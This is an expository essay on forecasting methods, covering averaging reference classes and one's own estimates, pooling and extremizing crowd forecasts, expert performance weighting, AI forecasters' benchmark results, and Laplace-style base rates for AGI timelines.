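Forecasters facing a new question usually have no record of how accurate each reference class has been, so equal weights are a sensible default. For example, a forecaster might set a forecast of AI progress halfway between a long-run trend and a recent one. But forecasters do know how many cases each class contains, and a rate from two cases is noisier than one from fifteen. Very different sample sizes are therefore a good reason to use unequal weights, as is obvious overlap between the classes.

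Forecasters also have little need to collect many classes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) mentions a 1978 finding by Libby and Blashfield that most of the improvement comes from combining the first two or three forecasts. If all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, averaging three forecasts achieves two-thirds of the reduction in variance that averaging an unlimited number would.

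### Averaging one's own estimates

A forecaster can make a second estimate by looking up another reference class. Psychologists have tested whether second estimates help, though mostly with general knowledge questions. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then had them guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 6.5 percent when the second was immediate and by 16 percent after three weeks, according to Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008). The delay probably helped because people remembered their first answers less well.

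Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether people could improve an estimate by averaging it with a second one of their own, without a long wait between the two. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events, and the first estimates were typically off by about 131 years. They then told half the students to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. The other half estimated again without these instructions. Averaging the two answers reduced the error by 4.1 percent for students with the instructions and 0.3 percent for those without. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1 percent.

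Averaging two estimates helps mainly when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, because their errors then partly cancel. This happened for 7.9 percent of pairs when students just estimated again, 13.6 percent when they followed the instructions and 17.6 percent when the second estimate came from someone else. Averaging still reduced accuracy for 12 of the 50 students who received the instructions.

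In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalyzed Herzog and Hertwig's data and found no advantage for the instructions. Students without the instructions had repeated their first answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for students who received them. Averaging two identical answers leaves the error unchanged. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement across the 40 questions, which was zero for 29 of the 51 students without instructions. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure, both groups improved by 5.1 years, or about 4 percent.

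In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people really are reluctant to change their answers, so a measure of improvement may reasonably reflect that reluctance. They accepted that the advantage of the instructions depends on the measure. There is still a case for averaging one's own estimates, but only a weak one for using these particular instructions.

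One of the steps, asking whether the first guess was too high or too low, may even do harm. In *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, Gaertig and Simmons (2021) ran nine experiments in which 8,465 people estimated things like other people's preferences, basketball results and stock prices. People who had to answer this question before guessing again were more likely to make a second guess that was more extreme than their first, in the same direction. The question reduced, and sometimes reversed, the benefit of averaging the two guesses when the correct answer was not extreme, but increased the benefit when it was.

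For rare events, averaging in a second guess can make a forecast worse if that guess goes too far the other way. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* describes an experiment in which people estimated the share of American adults who own a cell phone, which was 95 percent. People who made their second guess from a disagreeing point of view often gave an extreme figure, and their averages got worse. Similarly, if the true probability of an event is 2 percent, someone who first says 3 percent and then argues for 40 percent will have an average of 21.5 percent.

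A second reference class probably gives a forecaster more new information than a second guess from memory, because it brings in different cases. But the same person chooses both classes and may make the same mistake twice. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) found that averaging many estimates from one person was barely better than averaging two estimates from different people.

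### Screening classes before averaging

The main objection to averaging is that an irrelevant class makes the forecast worse. Suppose four relevant classes all have a rate of 10 percent, which is also the true probability, and a fifth, irrelevant class has a rate of 70 percent. The arithmetic mean of the five rates is 22 percent, more than double the true probability, and the geometric mean of odds gives 17 percent. The median is still 10 percent, but it wouldn't protect the forecast if most of the classes were irrelevant.

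Herzog and Hertwig worked out when averaging in a second estimate helps. A second estimate on the same side of the truth as the first helps only if it is closer to the truth. One on the other side helps as long as its error is less than three times as large as the first's. Suppose the true probability is 10 percent and the current forecast is 12 percent. A second class with equal weight then helps only if its rate is between 4 and 12 percent. If the current forecast is 30 percent, any class with a lower rate helps. Averaging is therefore riskier for forecasters who have already found a good class than for those whose first forecast is poor.

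The usual reply is that forecasters should screen classes for relevance before averaging them. That might exclude the general death rate for women of Ghislaine Maxwell's age. This reply seems right, but the screening has to depend on how the outcome comes about. If forecasters drop classes because their rates look too high or too low, the average will only confirm what they already believed. Defining classes before looking at the outcomes helps here too.

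Screening also can't remove a mistake that all the classes share. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends weighting several classes by relevance and then adjusting the result for what the forecaster knows about the case. It mentions the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades until power consumption and heat problems broke the trend in 2004. Anyone who had averaged the growth rates of several earlier periods would have predicted further growth.

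One commenter doubted that experts had seen this coming. A researcher checked the semiconductor industry's reports and found warnings of a possible wall between 2003 and 2005. Yet the editions from 2001 to 2005 listed future processor speeds that proved far too high, though the industry called these targets rather than predictions. It didn't sharply lower them until 2007.

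## Pooling forecasters who start from different classes

A forecaster who averages several reference classes may have made the same mistake in choosing each one. Members of a crowd choose their classes separately, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Pooling, or combining their forecasts into one, can therefore settle a dispute over classes without discussion.

Suppose the true probability of an event is 25 percent, and three forecasters use classes with rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent. Two are too low, by 15 and 5 points, and one is 15 points too high. Their average is 23.3 percent, less than 2 points off. For any set of forecasts,

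squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Here that is 158.33 − 155.56 = 2.78 squared percentage points. The individual errors are large, but they are in different directions, so they mostly cancel.

If all three forecasters had used the 40 percent class, the variance would be zero and the average would be 15 points too high. Adding a thousand people who chose the same class wouldn't help. Most crowds fall somewhere in between. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, note that pooling still helps when people's errors have a positive correlation, but less. If forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, averaging n of them leaves this share of one person's error variance:

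r + (1 − r)/n

With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters leave 55 percent of it, and even an enormous crowd leaves half.

An average also weights each class by its popularity. If 80 of 100 forecasters use the 40 percent class and ten use each of the other two, the average is 35 percent. This weighting is a problem if people prefer the 40 percent class because a famous case came to mind first, rather than because it fits best.

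### The Good Judgment Project's steps

The Good Judgment Project did more than take a plain average. In the last of its four seasons, which had 136 questions, it pooled forecasts in four steps:

1. Keep only recent forecasts. For ordinary teams, this meant roughly the latest 20 percent of forecasts on a question, and for superforecasters the latest 73 percent.
2. Give more weight to people with better records. The most accurate ordinary forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one, and the most accurate superforecaster about 13 times as much. How often people updated, the time they spent on the site and their test scores mattered less.
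3. Take the weighted average.
4. Extremize it, which means moving it away from 50 percent.

The project set the strength of each step using the earlier seasons, so the last season was a fair test. Atanasov and colleagues compared the result with a plain average of everyone's latest forecast. The Brier scores are on the doubled scale, from 0 to 2:

| Forecasters | Plain average | All four steps | Reduction |
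|---|---|---|---|
| 139 superforecasters in teams | 0.166 | 0.156 | 6% |
| 430 others in teams | 0.228 | 0.203 | 11% |

The steps helped, but the choice of people mattered more. A plain average of superforecasters' forecasts beat the full procedure applied to everyone else's, even when the average included only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people. According to AI Impacts, the project's official forecasts beat a plain average of ordinary forecasters' forecasts by more than 60 percent, but individual superforecasters did almost as well as the official forecasts.

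*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues, 2012), an early report on the project, compared the steps separately. Extremizing helped most and weighting people by their test scores helped least. Extremizing the average worked much better than extremizing each person's forecast before averaging. The median, which needs no such adjustment, came a close second.

Later data from Good Judgment Inc, the project's commercial successor, show a similar pattern. Its white paper *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021) covers 108 questions that both superforecasters and the public answered. Pooling cut the superforecasters' average error from 0.166 to 0.146 and the public's from 0.259 to 0.195. The public gained more, but its pooled forecast was still less accurate than the average individual superforecaster's.

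The choice of pooling method can change which of two forecasting systems looks more accurate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, either in markets or by stating probabilities. The market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result, the teams who stated probabilities were more accurate than the markets.

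### Extremizing

The usual way to extremize is to multiply the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by a number greater than 1. A pooled forecast of 70 percent has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33, and log odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.5 gives log odds of 1.27, which correspond to odds of 3.56 and a probability of about 78 percent.

Ungar and colleagues explain why an average tends to need extremizing. People who know little about a question should stay near 50 percent. If one person has good evidence and says 90 percent, while another knows nothing and says 50, the average is 70 percent. The second person has lowered the forecast by 20 points without any evidence against the event. Extremizing the average to 78 percent reverses part of that drop.

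Extremizing can also be right when everyone gives the same number. Suppose two forecasters start from 50 percent, see independent pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70 percent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had seen both would have odds of (7/3)², which is a probability of about 84 percent. If the two forecasters had read the same article instead, the right answer would still be 70 percent. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5 is a compromise between these cases. Whoever pools the forecasts can't tell which case applies from the forecasts alone, and needs to know what evidence the forecasters used.

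In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar treat forecasters as drawing on partly overlapping sources, and argue that differences in what people know often matter more than random noise in their judgments. The project's settings fit this idea. Ungar and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 to 4 in the first year, which would turn 70 percent into at least 93. By the last season it was 1.5 for ordinary teams, whose members shared information, and 1.32 for superforecaster teams. Other things changed too, so this isn't a clean test of how much overlap matters.

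#### When forecasters share a base rate

Moving a forecast away from 50 percent makes sense if the forecasters began at 50 percent, but often they began at a base rate. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* therefore describes extremizing more precisely as moving a forecast away from a prior probability, the probability before anyone considered their own evidence.

Suppose two forecasters start from a base rate of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each has separate evidence that doubles the odds, so each says 18 percent. Someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent. Multiplying the log odds of the 18 percent forecast by 1.5 gives 9.5 percent, which is below the base rate even though both forecasters had reasons to go above it. Extremizing away from 10 percent with the same multiplier gives 24 percent, which is closer to 31 percent but still too low.

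Extremizing can cause a large error in the forecast of a rare event, and the error can be hard to see in the score. If everyone knows only that the base rate is 2 percent, they should all say 2 percent, but extremizing lowers the pooled forecast to 0.3 percent. If 2 percent was correct, this adds only 0.0003 to the expected Brier score on the ordinary scale, which would be hard to detect in a tournament. An insurer who used the new figure would charge about a seventh of the right premium.

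Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, tested the choice of starting point on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. About 36 percent of them had resolved yes. With more weight on recent forecasts, the Brier scores on the ordinary scale were:

| Pooling method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Average of log odds | 0.116 |
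| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.106 |

The last two rows use a multiplier that approaches about 1.73 for large crowds. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden didn't fit it to the Metaculus results. They derived it as the choice that performs best in the worst case, assuming that each additional forecaster adds less information than the one before. Sevilla did calculate the 36 percent from the same questions, which he calls "in a sense cheating", though the share of yes answers had been fairly stable over time.

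The 36 percent is also the base rate of a reference class, all resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Someone forecasting a war or a merger could choose a different class and extremize away from its base rate instead. A commenter on Sevilla's post proposed asking well-calibrated people with little knowledge of the subject for a starting point, then measuring how far the experts' forecasts are from it.

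None of this works well when forecasters disagree about the starting point. Suppose half of a crowd uses a class with a rate of 10 percent, the other half uses one with a rate of 30 percent, and nobody knows anything else. The average is 20 percent. Multiplying its log odds by 1.5 gives 11 percent, close to the first group's rate, although nobody has offered evidence for that rate. A crowd that disagrees about classes should normally not adjust its average.

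It is also still disputed whether extremizing helps at all. An expert whom AI Impacts interviewed thought its success in the tournament was a fluke, and one would expect it to produce frequent small gains and occasional large losses. But Atanasov and colleagues chose the 1.32 multiplier using earlier seasons, then applied it to prices from a market of superforecasters in the final season, and the doubled Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.161. This is reasonable evidence for mild extremizing on questions like the tournament's, most of which resolved within months.

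### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The Good Judgment Project could weight forecasters by their records because they answered dozens of questions a season. A panel of volcanologists or reactor engineers usually has no such record. Roger Cooke, then a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to create a short one. Researchers ask the experts seed questions about quantities in their field whose true values the researchers know, or will soon know, but the experts do not. In this method, known as performance weighting, the answers determine how much weight each expert gets on the questions that matter.

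For each quantity, an expert usually gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value with a 50 percent chance, and a high value with a 95 percent chance. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45 percent of the time, and above the high value 5 percent of the time. The method measures how far the expert's results are from this pattern:

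distance = sum over the four intervals of (observed share × ln(observed share/expected share))

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a distance at least this large by chance. Comparing 2N times the distance to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives this probability, where N is the number of seed questions.

Suppose expert A answers ten seed questions, and the truth falls in the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. The distance is 0.044 and the calibration score is 0.83. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so the truth falls outside B's range six times out of ten, which gives a distance of 0.75 and a score of 0.0018.

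The information score is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower compared with a broad background range. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. Even if B's information score is three times A's and B clears the cutoff, A gets over 99 percent of the weight. Calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds, and narrow ranges rarely make up for that. If A and B used different reference classes, the panel's forecast will rest almost entirely on A's.

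Performance weights will nearly always look good on the seed questions used to set them, so whether they beat equal weights depends on the test. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and checked the pooled answer to the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 panels. Chance alone would produce at least 9 about one time in five, so Clemen saw little evidence that performance weights beat equal weights on new questions.

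Cooke replied, correctly, that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. An expert who answers a question badly scores better once it is removed, and so gets more weight when the pool is tested on that question. Removing a question that expert B missed raises B's calibration score from 0.0018 to 0.0085, while removing one where B's range contained the truth lowers it to 0.0007. B's score is therefore about 13 times as high for the questions B gets wrong as for those B gets right.

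Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) used a test that reduces this problem. They set weights with 80 percent of the seed questions, scored the pooled answers on the remaining 20 percent, and averaged the scores over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would happen less than one time in a thousand.

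However, the advantage came from narrower ranges. The test multiplies a calibration score by an informativeness score, and on the held-out questions, performance weights were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights but roughly twice as informative. Someone who mainly needs ranges that contain the truth could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke invented the method, though he and Colson used the same 33 panels to document its weaknesses.

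#### Seed questions and unprecedented events

Seed questions can show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow, and an expert who is badly overconfident about known quantities is probably no less overconfident about unknown ones. Seed questions are much less useful for checking whether the expert has chosen the right class for an event that has never happened.

Suppose one economist expects AI to affect growth as electricity did, and another expects a new era in which growth becomes many times faster. Researchers could use a seed question about next quarter's employment to set each economist's weight in the pool. The two classes imply almost the same answer, so the economists could get identical weights and still disagree about 2040. Better seed questions would resolve soon and have different answers under the two classes, but there may be few of these.

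Small probabilities are also hard to check. If each event in a set has a 1 percent chance of happening, a researcher needs roughly a hundred of them to distinguish an expert who says 1 percent from one who says 5. Panels often have only ten or twenty seed questions. Those hundred events would also have precedents, so the researcher would still have to argue that the unprecedented event belongs with them.

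### What discussion adds

Averaging can't fix a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and weighting can fix it only by giving more weight to someone who didn't make it. In a discussion, one person who knows better can tell the others. In the earlier virus example, the one person who looked up the genetic sequence in a database has little effect on the median, but if the team talks, the others can check the database too.

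The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing others' forecasts, to trade in a market, or to join a team of 15 to 20. Team members explained their forecasts to one another online but didn't have to agree on a number. Ungar and colleagues found that teams beat people working alone. Seeing other people's forecasts without discussion also helped, despite the worry that people would copy each other.

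Later results suggest that discussion isn't the only way to get this benefit, and that traders who never speak to each other can still pass on information through the price. The early markets, which were less accurate than the teams' weighted and extremized forecasts, matched buyers with sellers. The project then tried markets in which an automated trader always offers a price, and these were more accurate, especially when few people were trading. In the last season, teams had doubled Brier scores of 0.203 for ordinary forecasters and 0.156 for superforecasters, against 0.215 and 0.173 in the newer markets. Atanasov and colleagues couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance.

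Discussion also makes people's errors more alike, so averaging cancels less of the error. The project limited this by discouraging superforecaster teams from sharing information with other teams. People could correct each other within a team, and the teams could still make different mistakes.

These experiments didn't separate teams that disagreed about facts from teams that disagreed about which past cases were relevant. Discussion plausibly helps with disputes over reference classes, but this is an inference. The inference is weakest when nobody on the team has a database to look at, as in debates between people who expect an AI catastrophe and people who don't.

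### AI forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a live contest in which ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI systems forecast the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

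The improvement may come partly from AI's skill at looking up base rates. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks people often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can ground nearly every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates.

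#### Objections to the ForecastBench result

Half the questions on ForecastBench come from data series such as stock prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

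But ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which higher is better. On market questions in August 2026 the scores were:

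| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Always says 50 percent | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models were hardly better than always forecasting 50 percent when they weren't given the price, and they still did worse than copying the price when they were. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each passes when tested alone, without that correction. Dominus argues that testing them alone is the fair approach because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

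Superforecasters also saw the market price, so the objection doesn't apply only to AI. But a high score may not show skill at choosing a reference class, because a forecaster who adjusts a market price is using the market's choice and may never have had to make one.

The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, objects that this is not the same as having both answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss and update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting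 Research Institute also warns that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

These objections weaken the claim of parity on ForecastBench more than they weaken the general claim. The Metaculus contest used the same questions for both sides, and the difference was small there too.

#### Averaging several runs

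AI can easily produce many forecasts, but those from copies of one model are not independent. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave AI agents a stored collection of web pages from October 2025 and asked them about events that resolved by the end of that year. They averaged two forecasts from separate runs of the best agent with one each from agents built on two other companies' models. The average had a Brier score of 0.125 on the ordinary scale, compared with 0.130 for the best agent alone.

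They also ran one agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50 percent, so no average of them could have been on the right side. The researchers picked these questions partly because an earlier system did badly on them, and some of the outcomes may have been surprises, so the share would be lower for typical questions.

One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike and said an indefinite one would follow. The best single agent relied on that announcement and gave a probability of 72 percent in one run and 75 percent in another. A more accurate system, which combined several techniques, gave 30 percent. It relied on the union's usual practice of allowing the government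 a few weeks after suspending a warning strike. No such strike took place, so rerunning the first agent had only repeated its mistake.

The opposite mistake also occurs. Expert human forecasters who reviewed the agent's worst forecasts found, among other errors, that it extrapolated too strictly from a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced that rate.

Combining sources helps when they contain different information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Adding more forecasters doesn't always improve accuracy. In Wilson's contest, the team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind.

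Averaging forecasts helps less when the forecasters share sources. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions and did as well as the market but no better. In one forecast, the system listed two market-based trackers as its outside view. Ten systems that all start from the same tracker will share its errors, and extremizing their average would wrongly treat that tracker as ten independent sources.

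#### Events without precedent

There is little evidence on how well AI forecasts events that have no close precedent. Good Judgment points out that the Forecasting Research Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both have long, detailed histories. According to Hatch, nobody has directly compared humans and AI on cases where data are sparse, such as emerging technology and strategic risk.

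AI forecasters also have not yet shown that they can answer conditional questions well, such as how a new policy would change the chance of a market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a test about a year earlier. Many questions about unprecedented events are conditional, because people want to know what would happen if someone built or banned something new.

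Progress in AI is the main area where top forecasters have repeatedly faced unprecedented events. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. One such result doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable, but because the human and AI forecasts were all low, no way of averaging them would have produced a high number.

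## Base rates for events that have never happened

An event that has never happened has an observed base rate of zero, but it may still be possible. A forecaster who used that rate as a probability in 1902 would have given powered airplane flight no chance of ever succeeding, and it succeeded the next year.

AI research began as a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. One of its main aims since then has been artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without building it. If the chance of success had been 5 percent every year, the probability of 64 failures in a row would have been only 4 percent. With a yearly chance of 1 percent, it would have been 53 percent, and with 0.1 percent, 94 percent.

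Years without the event are good evidence against a high annual chance, but they can hardly distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Over the next 16 years, those rates give chances of 15 percent and 1.6 percent, so forecasters need something besides the count of years without the event to choose between them.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumed that, before the first trial, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

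The same method works for a run of failures. A given value of p makes n failures in a row happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes high values of p less plausible. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p, weighted by these probabilities:

∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1/((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1/(n + 1)] = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If there have been s successes in n trials, the same reasoning gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

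After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5 percent. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. This leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036.

That answer depends heavily on when the count begins. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) compares several start dates. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to the human brain's, gives 20 failures and a 43 percent chance by 2036. Starting in 1800, around the industrial revolution, gives 220 failures and a 7 percent chance.

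The length of a trial matters much less, at least after 64 years. Two-year trials give 19.5 percent and one-month trials give 20.0 percent. It matters a lot at the start of the period, though, because Laplace's rule always gives the first trial a 50 percent chance, however short it is. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI an 83 percent chance of arriving within ten years using two-year trials, 91 percent using one-year trials and 99 percent using one-month trials.

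The choice of what counts as a trial can change the forecast a lot. If each trial is one year of work by one researcher, the field's growth means that many more trials will happen in the 16 years to 2036 than in any earlier 16 years. Laplace's rule then gives a 71 percent chance that the event happens by then.

Laplace's rule also implies that a run of failures has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Davidson shows how this can be a mistake with the example of a new building that has stood for one month. The rule implies about an even chance that it will fall within the next month, but most buildings stand for much longer. The rule leaves out this kind of knowledge about similar cases.

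### Replacing the 50 percent

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, is the fullest attempt to set a starting probability for AGI from reference classes. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how many researchers and how much computing power had gone into AI, and on whether AGI had arrived. This person could consider how long other ambitious projects took, but wouldn't know what any AI system could do. He wanted a starting point that forecasters could then adjust for evidence about AI itself.

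The main input is the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success assigned to the first period of effort, before any failure has been seen. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2. Davidson kept the one imaginary success but allowed more imaginary failures, 1/f − 1 of them. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(1/f + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

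m/(1/f − 1 + n + m)

If the first-year chance f is 1/300, then 64 years without the event reduce the chance for the next year to 1/364. The chance that it happens within the next 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent.

This is partial pooling for a narrow class with no successes. The forecaster gives the broad rate, f, the strength of 1/f cases. Under the earlier formula, choosing that strength means believing that the success rates of comparable projects have a standard deviation of about f. Davidson also tried half that strength, counting half an imaginary success instead of one, which lowers the estimate from 4.2 percent to 3.6 percent.

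A low f makes the start date much less important:

| Start date | Failures by 2020 | AGI by 2036, f = 1/2 | AGI by 2036, f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 220 | 7% | 3.0% |
| 1956 | 64 | 20% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | 20 | 43% | 4.8% |

People have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, so someone could argue for counting failures from a much earlier date. Counting every year equally from 5000 BC gives about 7,000 failures and a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 0.2 percent, almost regardless of f. Davidson instead weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, because a year in ancient Egypt was much less likely to produce AGI than a year in the 1990s. This made the years before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3 percent.

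The failures also matter less when f is low. With f = 1/1000, the chance of success within 16 years is 1.6 percent before any failures and 1.5 percent after 64 of them. On Davidson's model, the long history of failed attempts to build AGI is good evidence against very high forecasts but can't justify a very low one, though people sometimes cite it to argue that AGI must be far off. A forecast of 1 percent has to come mainly from believing that AGI looked extremely hard in 1956.

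### What the classes suggest

Davidson used four reference classes to choose f. The table gives the value or limit he took from each, and the chance of AGI by 2036 that it implies if each year from 1956 counts as one trial.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000 | Above 0.5% | Most informative |
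| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% | |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% | |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

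For ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successful research efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. If f is 1/N, the model gives an even chance of success within N − 1 years, so a median of 75 years suggests an f of 1/76. But the list contains only successes, so it leaves out any field that tried for a century and failed, which would count against a high f. Davidson's conservative estimate allows for this by assuming a 25 percent chance of success within 100 years, which gives an f of 1/300. His optimistic estimate assumes an even chance within 50 years, which gives 1/50.

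Davidson used the second class, high-impact technologies under development in 2020, to check the method. He assumed that fields were trying to build about ten such technologies. A high first-trial probability for each would mean several arriving every decade, which seems far too many. Davidson expected fewer than one in two decades, so he set an upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. A stricter assumption of fewer than one in four decades gave a limit of 1/300. He put very little trust in either number.

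Technologies that transformed society also give an upper limit, because AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than transformative technologies in general. Davidson assumed that history had seen two, and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. This gave a limit of 1/130 per year. But he thought that perhaps no past technology had an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case this class is empty too.

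Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative class because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. AI Impacts followed a set of notable conjectures and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year, a rate that AI sharply increased in 2026.

He combined the four by judgment rather than a formula and chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for f, the first-trial probability, with a best guess of "~1/300, perhaps higher". That range gives a probability of 1.5 to 8.9 percent by 2036. Epoch AI mistakenly reports his best guess for f as 4 percent, which is the probability by 2036 implied by 1/300. An f of 4 percent would give about 15 percent by 2036.

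Most of the disagreement in the table is within a single class. Two people could agree that ambitious technologies are the right comparison, yet one could give AGI a 0.5 percent chance and the other 12 percent, depending on how many failures they think the list leaves out. The estimates from the other three classes fall between those figures. For an event that has never happened, a more complete record of failed projects might therefore help settle the dispute more than a better argument about which class to use.

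### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI is presumably more likely to produce AGI than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also tried a version in which each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent working on AI. Each doubling of that total then counts as the same number of trials, whether the field is small or large.

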